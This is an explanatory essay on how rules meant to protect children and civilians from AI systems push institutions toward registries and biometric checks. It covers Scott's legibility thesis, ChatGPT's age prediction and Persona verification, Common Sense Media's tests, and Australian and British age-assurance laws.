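# When AI safety rules push institutions to make people machine-legible

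## What it means to make people legible to a machine

Many rules that govern AI systems protect only some people. A law may oblige a company's chatbot to treat a fifteen-year-old differently from an adult. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, including attacks that software helped to plan. American surveillance law gives citizens protections that foreigners abroad do not have. A protective rule is a law, contract term or company policy that requires an AI system to treat some people differently for their protection. The people it covers are protected persons.

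To follow an AI safety rule that protects a particular group, such as children or civilians, an institution usually has to know who belongs to that group, and often it doesn't. Teenagers and young adults type in much the same way, and some fighters, like civilians, wear no uniform. So the institution looks for better information, and may end up storing dates of birth, face scans, fingerprints and lists of names. The question is whether rules written to protect people from machines push institutions to tag those people, record their physical features and keep registries, meaning lasting lists of identified people and their categories.

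Such an institution is trying to increase what political theory calls legibility, the degree to which an institution can identify, count and classify people from its own records or sensors. The idea is older than AI and comes largely from the history of taxation.

### Surnames and land maps

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) began as an attempt to explain why states have so often been hostile to nomads and other people who move around, and it grew into a general account of government. Premodern officials knew very little about who their subjects were, where they lived or what they owned. They could not tax or conscript people they could not find, so over several centuries they rearranged society to make people easier to locate.

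Permanent surnames were one result. Most Europeans had none until at least the fourteenth century. Villagers didn't need them, but outside tax collectors did. Scott imagines a tax roll on which nine men in ten share six first names (John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard and Henry). The clerk wrote down a second name for each man, inventing one if the man offered none. Many of these men probably never learned their recorded names. When Florence attempted a census in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. These differences roughly matched the reach of the tax office.

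This history bears directly on AI rules because people who had good reason to avoid the register came to have a reason to be in it. A medieval taxpayer might have preferred to stay anonymous, but once he had to pay, he wanted the record to identify him accurately so that he would not pay twice. Later, when English law tied land to inheritance by the eldest son, carrying the father's surname became part of the son's claim to the property.

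Scott's other main example is the cadastral map, a survey that numbers every plot of land and links it to an owner who owes the tax. Villagers had no use for such a map, since they knew who held which meadow. In parts of Russia, a household might farm ten or fifteen scattered strips, which the village reshuffled from time to time as families grew or shrank. Villagers found this system simple and managed it by moving small stakes, but surveyors found it almost impossible to map. Reformers therefore tried to change the land to suit the map, replacing the strips with consolidated farms that each had one identifiable owner. Some peasants registered a consolidation on paper and went on farming their strips. Elsewhere people had less room to evade. In India, a British land settlement turned those who paid the tax into full owners, and millions of cultivators lost customary rights that the new records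 had no place for.

It would be easy to read all this as an argument that registers lead to catastrophe. Scott's claim is narrower. A full-scale disaster, such as forced collectivization in the Soviet Union, needs four conditions together:

- officials have simplified society into maps, categories and registers;
- planners hold what Scott calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that they can redesign society on scientific lines;
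- an authoritarian state is willing to use its full force to carry out the design;
- civil society is too weak to resist.

Scott calls the registers, taken alone, "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft" and notes that welfare and public health also depend on them. On his account, an age register in a working democracy is not a step towards disaster.

But the conditions can arise separately. The Netherlands had an exceptionally thorough population registry before the German occupation. In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office used that registry, the business registry and a compulsory registration of Jews to draw a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map and the lists of residents guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported sixty-five thousand people from the city. In Scott's account, the Dutch records gave the Nazi authorities the means to carry out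 their purpose.

### Scott's critics, and the move from states to software

Being illegible can also harm people. In a symposium on Scott's work in Cato Unbound, a journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, the economist Brad DeLong gave the example of the sixth-century emperor Justinian, who could not see what happened on the empire's great estates. Landlords there hired away imperial soldiers as private enforcers, and the emperor's ignorance did not make their tenants any freer. A state cannot defend its people from local bullies if it cannot see them. Similarly, a platform that cannot tell children from adults cannot apply rules meant to protect children. Defenders of national and refugee identity systems argue that registration itself benefits the people registered.

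Other contributors objected that Scott conflates standardization with coercion. Donald Boudreaux, also an economist, noted that a standard identifier lets strangers lend to each other. Timothy Lee, a technology scholar, described the internet as a standard that people joined because it was useful, and that makes them easy to find only if they want to be found. Scott replied that coercion comes in degrees. Scott's extreme example was the Dutch colonial government in Batavia, on Java, which decided that a loosely connected set of people were "Chinese" and gave them their own courts, schools and headmen. After about sixty years, the category had become an identity that people lived by.

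Another complaint is that markets and firms simplify too. Scott had conceded this in the book, adding that for capitalists "simplification must pay". A global grain market cannot run on knowledge of individual farms any more than a tax office can. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes what seems the more damaging criticism in *High Modernism made our world*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter. He argues that Scott was very good on what goes wrong with large simplifying systems but never offered a general alternative. Almost nobody wants to give up what those systems provide, so the harder job is deciding which simplifications are worth having, and Scott's theory gives limited help with that.

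Sociologists have since applied the argument to private databases. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, describe a "data imperative" that leads modern organizations to collect as much personal data as they can because their advisers recommend it, their competitors do it and the technology allows it. These organizations expect the data to be valuable eventually, even if nobody can yet analyse it. The data imperative is a serious alternative to the idea that safety rules cause data collection. If firms gather everything anyway, a rule may only give them a respectable reason for doing so.

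The same article describes an opposite case. In the early 1970s, American federal rules barred lenders from using race, sex or marital status to decide who qualified for loans. Lenders overhauled their rating systems and began collecting detailed records of each person's spending and saving, which let them judge applicants without the forbidden categories. Modern credit scoring was partly an unplanned result of these anti-discrimination rules, and by the 2010s employers and landlords were also checking the scores.

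Anyone could see redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, on a map, but credit scores are individual and abstract, and few people can tell why theirs is low. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) draws a general contrast from this. Bureaucratic categories were crude, but people knew which one they were in and could fight over it. Machine-learning categories are narrower and shift as new data comes in, and the people inside them often don't know they exist. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, written for the Belfer Center by the technologists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, adds that institutions now delegate to AI the mapmaking that Scott's officials did themselves, and let other automated tools act on the result. A population can therefore become legible to a system while the person nominally in charge understands very little of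 it.

### Enveloping, and a vest for warehouse workers

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) uses "enveloping" for the practice of shaping surroundings so that a limited machine can work in them. He argues that this once happened inside appliances and factories and now happens to the world at large. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Floridi's later work uses the dishwasher to explain the idea. Engineers built a box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean the dishes, rather than a robot that washes them at a sink.

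In 2019, Amazon's warehouse robots worked in caged-off areas, following bar codes and routes mapped in advance, according to Fortune (2019). Workers sometimes had to enter these areas to make a repair or pick up a fallen item, so Amazon introduced a sensor vest that robots could detect. Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans* (2019) reports that the robots slow down and steer away from the wearer, so the operation does not have to shut down for a quick fix. The vest looks like a belt on a pair of suspenders and works alongside the robots' own obstacle detection, according to Fox News's *Amazon workers get high-tech belts to keep them safe among warehouse robots* (2019), which reports that Amazon had introduced it at more than 25 sites. HRM Online's *A new device communicates with other robots to keep workers safe* quotes Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon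 Robotics, as saying that robots could now detect a person from farther away, without the worker having to mark out a zone first.

So Amazon made the worker easier to detect instead of relying on the robot's vision alone. This is marking, which means attaching a sign, tag or signal to a person, place or thing so that a machine can recognise its category. It looks like a sensible protective measure, and it requires little information, since the vest only has to signal that a person is present, not who they are. It becomes worrying if the signal carries a name, or if the robots come to rely on it so heavily that anyone without a vest is less safe than before.

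An envelope can also restrict the machine. *AI and the path to envelopment* recommends confining AI systems to physical or virtual "microenvironments" where they can do their job without harming anyone. This requires knowledge of the machine, including its training data, inputs, outputs and boundaries, but not of the people outside. For example, a cage around a robot protects passers-by without any information about them, though it also keeps the robot from doing anything useful outside it.

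### From a rule to a registry

Put together, these ideas suggest a way in which protection could produce registries that nobody set out to build:

1. A protective rule obliges an institution to sort people into protected and unprotected.
2. The system that does the sorting makes mistakes.
3. People contest the mistakes by proving who they are.
4. The institution stores the proofs.
5. Someone reuses the store for another purpose.

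Any classifier makes two kinds of mistakes, including the one that estimates the ages of ChatGPT's users. A missed protected person is someone the rule covers but the system treats as unprotected, such as a child who gets the adult chatbot. A wrongly restricted person is an adult who gets the children's version. Both kinds of mistakes are more common in some groups than in others. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations, which puts small groups and people who seldom appear in the training data at a disadvantage.

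*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) discusses Clearview AI, which collected public photographs from the internet to identify faces. Anyone who wanted to opt out had to send the company an image of a government identity document, which was better data than Clearview had started with.

Reuse is the best documented historically. Function creep is the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and the American Social Security number is a standard example. As Fourcade and Healy recount, the government introduced the number during the New Deal to track the earnings of workers in one insurance programme. The tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s, Medicare in 1965 and the military in 1969, and from 1970 the law required banks to collect it. Over about sixty years it became a de facto national identity number, although the government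 insisted at every stage that it did not want one.

Still, the sequence can stop at any point. People won't contest an error they never notice, and Farrell and Fourcade's invisible categories make errors harder to notice. An institution may check a document and then delete it. It may also accept an attribute proof, which digitally proves one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing who the person is. Because every step has to happen, the whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely. For example, if five independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, all five will happen only about a third of the time.

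Much depends on how the institution chooses to comply in the first place. It has five basic options.

- Infer. The system guesses a person's category from behaviour, appearance or other data, without asking for proof. This causes the least friction, but it requires watching everyone, protected or not.
- Ask. The person states a category and the system believes it. Very little data changes hands, and anyone willing to lie gets through.
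- Mark. The person carries a sign that a machine can read, as with the vest. A mark need not contain a name, but it announces the category to everyone with a reader, including people who mean harm.
- Enroll. The institution records the person's identity or body measurements so that it can recognise them later. Measurements that serve this purpose, such as a face, fingerprint or iris, are biometric data. Enrollment can be the most accurate method, and it leaves the most behind.
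- Protect everyone alike. The system gives all users the child's version, or spares all buildings, and has no need to sort anyone. The cost falls on the people who did not need the protection and on whoever wanted to serve or target them.

Institutions can combine these methods. Using inference for most people and enrollment for those who object is a particular concern, because it looks mild from outside but sends the people with a grievance to the identity check.

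### Where the threshold falls

How many people end up with a grievance depends partly on arithmetic. Let p be the probability, on the system's evidence, that a given person is protected. Let M be the cost of a missed protected person and R the cost of a wrongly restricted one. Treating the person as unprotected carries an expected cost of p·M, since that choice is wrong with probability p. Treating the person as protected carries an expected cost of (1−p)·R. The system should therefore protect when

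p·M ≥ (1−p)·R.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p·(R+M) ≥ R, and so

p ≥ R/(R+M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as the other error (M = 4R), the threshold is R/5R, or 20%. If a miss is nineteen times as bad (M = 19R), it is R/20R, or 5%.

Suppose 1,000 people each look 10% likely to be minors and the estimate is accurate, so 100 are minors and 900 are adults.

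| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Cost of restricting nobody | Cost of restricting all 1,000 | Better choice | Resulting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 4R | 20% | 400R | 900R | restrict nobody | 100 minors missed |
| M = 19R | 5% | 1,900R | 900R | restrict everyone | 900 adults restricted |

The two rows use the same classifier and differ only in the penalty. Under the heavier penalty, 900 adults have a reason to identify themselves. A perfect identity check on this group would save the institution up to 400R under the lighter penalty and up to 900R under the heavier one, so the heavier penalty can justify a more expensive and intrusive check. Even so, if missing a child really is nineteen times worse than annoying an adult, as the heavier penalty implies, restricting all 1,000 people is the right decision on the evidence available.

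The formula also sets the default when unsure, which is how a system treats someone whose category it cannot determine. If a service has no information about new users except that a tenth of them are minors, then at M = 19R every new user starts out restricted.

The institution will weigh the costs it feels, which may differ from the costs to the people affected. A regulator's fine raises its estimate of M, while an adult's irritation may add little to R, so the threshold falls even lower. In war the pressure can go the other way, because R becomes the cost of sparing a fighter. A commander who sets R high relative to M will demand strong evidence before treating anyone as a civilian, which leaves civilians to prove their status.

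### What would count as evidence

A plausible mechanism does not prove that a protective rule led to a registry. Companies and governments had many reasons to collect personal data before anyone wrote a rule about AI, so a registry that exists alongside such a rule may not have resulted from it. Three facts would together make a good case that the rule was responsible.

- The rule came before the data collection, or at least before the institution decided on it.
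- The institution gave the rule as its reason, preferably in documents that it did not write for publicity.
- The institution would not otherwise have gathered the data.

Dates are usually easy to establish. Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because protecting children or soldiers sounds better than profit or control, and an official may give that reason for a system that was already on order. The last item matters most and is the hardest to show. The best evidence for it is a comparison with the same company in a country without the rule, or with a similar agency that complied in some other way. If a firm demands face scans only where the law requires age checks, the law is probably the cause.

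Credit scoring is a mixed case. The anti-discrimination rules preceded the overhaul of the rating systems, and Fourcade and Healy describe the overhaul as a response to them. But lenders stood to profit from detailed records anyway, and American rating agencies had kept files on borrowers since the nineteenth century. The rules very likely affected when lenders built the new systems and what form they took, but it is uncertain whether lenders would have gathered much the same data a decade later without them.

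## ChatGPT's attempt to tell teenagers from adults

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would start separating teenage ChatGPT users from adults. Three weeks earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot, had sued the company. Waters (2025) reported in *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* that American lawmakers and regulators were also asking harder questions about chatbots and minors. The age-separation policy was OpenAI's own, but the company adopted it under considerable legal and political pressure.

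OpenAI was fairly open about the tradeoff. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people tell AI systems increasingly personal things and that their privacy deserves protection, but that this principle conflicted with others. A companion post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), ranked teen safety above both privacy and freedom. *OpenAI policy for teens* (2025), a blog post from the same day, quotes Altman on the practical consequence: "we have to separate users who are under 18 from those who aren't". Adults might eventually have to verify their age as a result, according to Edwards (2025) in *ChatGPT may soon require ID verification from adults, CEO says*.

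The policy came before the age checks, and OpenAI gave it as the reason for them. These are two of the three facts needed to tie a rule to a data collection. The third, that OpenAI would not have checked ages without the policy, is harder to establish because the company also had commercial interests.

### Adult mode and teen mode

In October 2025 Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, and suggested this would help growth and revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, recounts that OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing and AI unanimously objected when the company briefed it in January 2026. Members expected the feature to foster emotional dependence and minors to get round any barrier. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming close bonds with the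 chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said it was still coming.

A company that sells erotica needs to keep children out, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to build an age classifier even if nobody had sued. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, gives both protecting teenagers and being able to "treat adults like adults" as motives. But the company kept predicting ages after it shelved adult mode, and five months later it built a teen product on the predictions. That suggests protecting teenagers was reason enough to keep the system going, whatever mix of reasons led OpenAI to start it.

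OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for certain accounts, and it uses no separate model, according to an October 2026 assessment, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists a study mode that guides students through problems, reminders to take a break, and limits on violent and sexual content. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language with a teenager or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and may receive an alert if the child seems to be in serious danger.

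### How an account gets its age category

OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13, so the system mostly has to tell people aged 13 to 17 from everyone older. It combines three of the methods from the previous section: asking, inferring and, for people who object to the inference, checking a face or a document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's help page on the subject, and its two announcements describe the process:

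1. The user gives an age when opening the account. Anyone who says they are between 13 and 17 goes straight into teen mode.
2. A model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. Its signals include the general topics of conversation, the hours at which the person uses ChatGPT, patterns of use over time, the age of the account and the age the user stated.
3. If the model predicts a minor, ChatGPT switches on teen mode. The company says it also defaults to the safer version when it is not confident or has incomplete information.
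4. A user whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.
5. An adult who wants to leave teen mode goes to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.

The prediction can change, and it can override a date of birth the user has already given, so someone who has used the adult version for years may open ChatGPT and find it in teen mode. In its descriptions of the system, OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight each signal carries or give error rates.

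The age-prediction model mostly uses data that OpenAI already had. A chatbot company stores conversations and times of use to run the service, and age prediction uses those records for a second purpose. This is a mild form of function creep, done for protection, and it affects adults as well as teenagers.

### What Persona and OpenAI keep

An identity document must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph, but users may cover the document's number. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie, which is a biometric check. In Italy, Persona may require both the selfie and the document. OpenAI says that it never receives the images and that Persona deletes them within seven days.

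OpenAI receives and stores a date of birth or an age estimate, which appears to be more than it said at first. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, written around the time of the January rollout, cites a statement on OpenAI's help site that Persona passes back only a yes or no. That would have been close to an attribute proof, at least from OpenAI's side, since the rule requires the company to know only whether someone has turned 18. A teenager's date of birth allows ChatGPT to move the account to the adult version on the right day, but OpenAI doesn't need a forty-year-old's date of birth to follow the rule.

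OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user passes an age check. Its help page offers the check, for eligible accounts, to people who do not want the company to guess their age. They can also object by email, but the most direct way for an adult to stop OpenAI analysing their conversations for signs of youth is to show their face or passport to third-party software. The people who care most about privacy therefore have the strongest reason to hand over a document. This may still be a reasonable trade, since the check happens once and the prediction otherwise continues for as long as the account exists.

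OpenAI describes a system that falls well short of a biometric registry. The faces and documents should be deleted within a week, leaving a list of accounts, each with an age category and sometimes a date of birth. How reassuring this is depends on whether Persona deletes what it is supposed to, and users have to take the two companies' word for that.

Being classified as a teenager gives a user only limited extra privacy. OpenAI says it shows no ads in teen accounts. But Common Sense Media found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations, as it does on adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

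### Twelve million minors, and how many adults

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the age-detection system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week. At that error rate, some 12 million minors a week could have had the adult version. This rough figure assumes that the rate applied to all minors, including those who gave their true age at sign-up, and OpenAI may have improved the model since.

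The Decoder doesn't report how often the model mistakes adults for minors, so the false-alarm rates here are illustrative. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose that 100 million are minors and 900 million are adults, and that the model wrongly flags 5% of the adults, or 45 million people. It would also correctly flag 88 million minors, so about a third of the 133 million accounts in teen mode would belong to adults. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 9 million adults, because the example assumes nine adults for every minor.

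OpenAI can shift this balance. Such a model normally produces a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before teen mode switches on. Suppose a more cautious setting would miss only 4% of minors but flag 20% of adults. As before, M is the harm of missing a minor and R is the harm of restricting an adult.

| Who gets teen mode | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Total cost if M = 4R | Total cost if M = 19R |
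|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that look clearly under 18 | 12 million | 45 million | 93 million R | 273 million R |
| Doubtful accounts as well | 4 million | 180 million | 196 million R | 256 million R |
| Everyone who has not verified | 0 | 900 million | 900 million R | 900 million R |

The first and second rows differ by the accounts of 8 million minors and 135 million adults, so each of these accounts is about 5.6% likely to be a minor's. Under the lighter penalty (M = 4R), the threshold formula gives a cut-off of 20%, and these accounts stay in the adult version. Under the heavier penalty (M = 19R), the cut-off drops to 5% and they go into teen mode, which raises the number of adults with a reason to show Persona a face or an ID from 45 million to 180 million.

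Not all of them would appeal, because many adults who use ChatGPT for things like spreadsheets would never notice teen mode or wouldn't care. If a third of the 45 million in the first row appealed, Persona would process 15 million people.

The third row has the lowest total harm only if missing a minor is more than 180 times as bad as restricting an adult. It's hard to say whether it is, because M is an average over very different cases. Getting the adult version does no harm to a 16-year-old revising algebra but might do great harm to a suicidal 13-year-old. OpenAI has no good way to measure M.

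### A week of pretending to be thirteen

Common Sense Media tested how quickly the system detects a child. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers would. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent to drive them places. ChatGPT never switched an account to teen mode, and no tester received a request to verify their age.

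Eventually the testers wrote outright that they were 13. The chatbot adjusted its replies, but the account was still classified as an adult's. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one answer that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." Information evidently does not pass between the model that writes the replies and the system that assigns the age category, or passes too slowly to matter within a week. Common Sense Media worries that a parent who sees such a reply will assume that the protections are on.

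These results fit poorly with the internal figure. If the system really caught 88% of minors, and each account were an independent trial, the chance of missing even three in a row would be less than 0.2% (0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12). One possible explanation is that a week is too short, because the model uses account age and patterns over time. Adults posing as children may also choose the right topics but fail to imitate children in other ways, or the live system may be less sensitive than the one that produced the 12% figure. A handful of accounts is too few to show which explanation is right or to estimate a miss rate.

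The test is better evidence of how the default works. OpenAI's policy is to choose the safer version when it has incomplete information. The test accounts were probably new, so OpenAI would have had very little information about them, yet they stayed in the adult version for the whole week. In practice, OpenAI seems to rely on a new user's stated age until other evidence outweighs it. This spares honest adults an identity check on their first day, but it also lets in any child who claims to be an adult.

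Fowler, who works with the institute at Common Sense Media that ran the test, concludes that OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster "or require stronger age checks before giving users access". The assessment goes further and recommends that OpenAI treat every user as underage until it has verified that they are an adult. This policy, the third row of the table, would close the gap that the testers found, and would also give hundreds of millions of adults a reason to identify themselves.

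Whether that would be worth it also depends on how much safer teen mode is, and the evidence is mixed. Common Sense Media sent the same 201 prompts to teen accounts before and after the August launch. Its psychiatrists thought every prompt called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one. But before asking adults for their passports, someone would need to know how much a child gains by moving out of the adult version. These tests don't show that, because OpenAI already treated the accounts in both rounds as minors'.

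OpenAI saw a draft of the assessment before publication. The one reply that Common Sense Media describes in detail is about parental alerts, not the age test. OpenAI said the alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" and directs adults to the identity check.

### The adults who objected

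Some adults had the opposite problem from the testers, because they were put in teen mode and could not leave it without a check. TechRadar reported early in 2026 that this had been happening to adult subscribers since OpenAI began testing the feature. Many objected more to the check than to being misclassified. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. Another promised to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Some suspected that the company was preparing to introduce full identity checks, and others feared that it would train models on their documents, which OpenAI denies.

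A few angry posts show that some people would rather leave than prove who they are to correct a mistake, though they can't show how common false alarms are. OpenAI loses money when people leave, so R is not zero for the company, and it has a reason to keep false alarms down. The fear of wider identity checks also has some basis. OpenAI said in September 2025 that adults might have to verify, and its help page now mentions separate notices requiring some accounts to verify by a deadline.

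### Other companies' age rules

Anthropic's terms limit its chatbot, Claude, to adults. In December 2025 the company said that it flags users who state in conversation that they are under 18, and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Most adults don't have to do anything. The method should catch a tester who says she is 13, but it would do little to detect a child who doesn't mention her age. Anthropic was then working on detecting subtler signs.

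Google lets children use its Gemini chatbot and separates under-13s from teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists a separate assessment of Gemini for each group, and rated it high risk for both. Google's YouTube has also estimated users' ages, and TechRadar notes that adults it mistook for minors made the same complaints.

Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. To enforce the ban, it planned to combine its own age model with outside services, including Persona. A ban on minors makes sorting users by age matter more, because an adult the system mistakes for a minor loses the main product instead of a few features.

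### Florida's request to keep minors out

Florida wants a court to impose a similar ban on ChatGPT. On 1 June 2026, the state sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other claims (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). It used Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

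On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI while the case continues. He asked the judge to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He also asked the judge to block the development of new models without independent safeguards. In the motion, he accused OpenAI of lacking adequate measures to keep minors out, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company. No hearing or ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

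If the judge grants the request about minors, OpenAI will have to know which users are under 18 and in Florida. Missing a minor would then breach a court order, which raises M and lowers the cut-off towards checking everyone. The request about younger children conflicts with this, because OpenAI would be barred from collecting a ten-year-old's data and would have to recognise the child while gathering as little as possible. An order limited to one state would at least allow a direct comparison between what OpenAI demands of adults in Florida and in Georgia.

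## Australian and British laws that make platforms check age

Australian law requires social media companies to tell children from adults, and British law requires the same of pornography sites. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own policy on teenagers and could, in principle, drop it. Part of the worry is about AI recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next. They are the most common way British children come across harmful content, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

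### What the two laws require

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, concluded that the law covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, according to its *Early days, early insights* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty. Companies risked fines of up to A$49.5 million, and the government said in June 2026 that it would double the maximum, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). The law lets platforms choose how to check age, but eSafety told them that a self-declared age is not enough on its own.

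Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 sets no minimum age for social media. It protects everyone under 18 from particular kinds of content. Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. Since July 2025, other services that allow pornography or material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to keep it from children, using age assurance that is "highly effective". Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. Ofcom lists seven that can meet the standard:

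- matching a photo ID to a live image of the person;
- estimating age from a face;
- asking the person's bank;
- asking their mobile network;
- checking a credit card;
- estimating age from an email address;
- using a digital identity service.

Typing in a date of birth does not qualify. Ofcom also left out inference from behaviour, the method OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. A service that relies on this method must show that it works, and must protect everyone the model has not yet judged to be an adult, including people who said they were over 18. ChatGPT did the opposite with Common Sense Media's test accounts.

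### Australia's limit on demanding ID

Under the Australian law, a platform can request a government identity document or the government's accredited Digital ID only if it offers a reasonable alternative. It must destroy the personal information it collects for an age check once that information has served its purpose. Britain leaves these matters mostly to general data protection law.

The limit probably did weaken the push towards documents. An Australian 16-year-old without a passport must have some other way to prove her age, so platforms have to build a second method anyway and may as well try it first. But the obvious alternative is a face scan, so the limit moves some of the pressure from documents to faces. Platforms can also still offer ID as a fallback when the software misjudges someone's age, and some users will find it the quickest way back into their accounts.

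The limit has not yet been seriously tested, because the platforms have checked so few people. If Australians have handed over few documents so far, lax enforcement may be as good an explanation as the law.

### Estimating age from a face

A developer builds an age estimator by training a neural network on photographs of people whose ages are known. The network then estimates the age of a new face as a number, such as 17.4. It does not need a name or a stored picture for comparison, so the company can delete the image at once. Many services add liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointing at a living person, not a photograph.

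Age estimates from faces are fairly rough. The American standards institute NIST tested six algorithms in an evaluation published in May 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the average error had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men. They also varied by region of birth, which is only indirect evidence about skin tone. Australia's government-commissioned trial of age assurance technology, which reported in 2025, also found lower accuracy for non-white users, and for girls and women close to an age limit. Ofcom says some British services have retrained their models after finding such gaps. Newer software is probably better than what NIST tested, but Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that Ofcom still says estimates can be several years out around the age of 16.

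Errors in a face scan's age estimate matter most near the legal age, where being off by three years can put a 15-year-old on the wrong side of the limit. Platforms usually deal with this by using a challenge age, an idea borrowed from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol. The platform sets the scan's threshold well above the legal age and sends everyone whose estimated age falls below it to a second check.

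Suppose the legal age is 16 and errors in age estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within three years of the person's real age.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds sent to a second check | 22-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% | 37% | 2% | under 0.1% |
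| 20 | 5% | 84% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | over 99% | 84% | 5% |

Raising the threshold to 25 keeps out nearly every 15-year-old, but it also requires most 22-year-olds to show a document. If age estimates have larger errors for one group, more people in that group face a second check. For example, if the standard deviation for women were four years, a threshold of 25 would send about 11% of 30-year-old women to a second check, compared with 5% of men the same age.

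In practice, many platforms have chosen lenient checks. Four of the five social media services that Ofcom examined in one part of its report used face estimation with no challenge age. In Australia, eSafety found platforms that let users scan their faces as often as they liked, according to SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches*. A 15-year-old with a 5% chance of passing each scan would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten if the scans were independent. They are not quite independent because the face is the same each time, but make-up and lighting can change the result.

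### Sixty-nine million checks in Britain

Between July and December 2025, users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services that Ofcom studied, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The services were the same and the main change was the law, so this is strong evidence that the law caused the increase. It is weaker evidence of what companies stored. The number of checks peaked in August and then declined, probably because users who had passed did not have to check again. This suggests that services usually keep at least a record that a certain account or device belongs to an adult.

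On average, the services judged 57.8% of the people who completed a check to be old enough. The rest included both children and adults whose age, as estimated from their faces, fell below a challenge age. Nobody knows how many adults were rejected, because only six services gave Ofcom figures on successful appeals and many have no appeals process. Some instead invite the user to try a different method, which may well mean providing a document if the user has failed a face scan.

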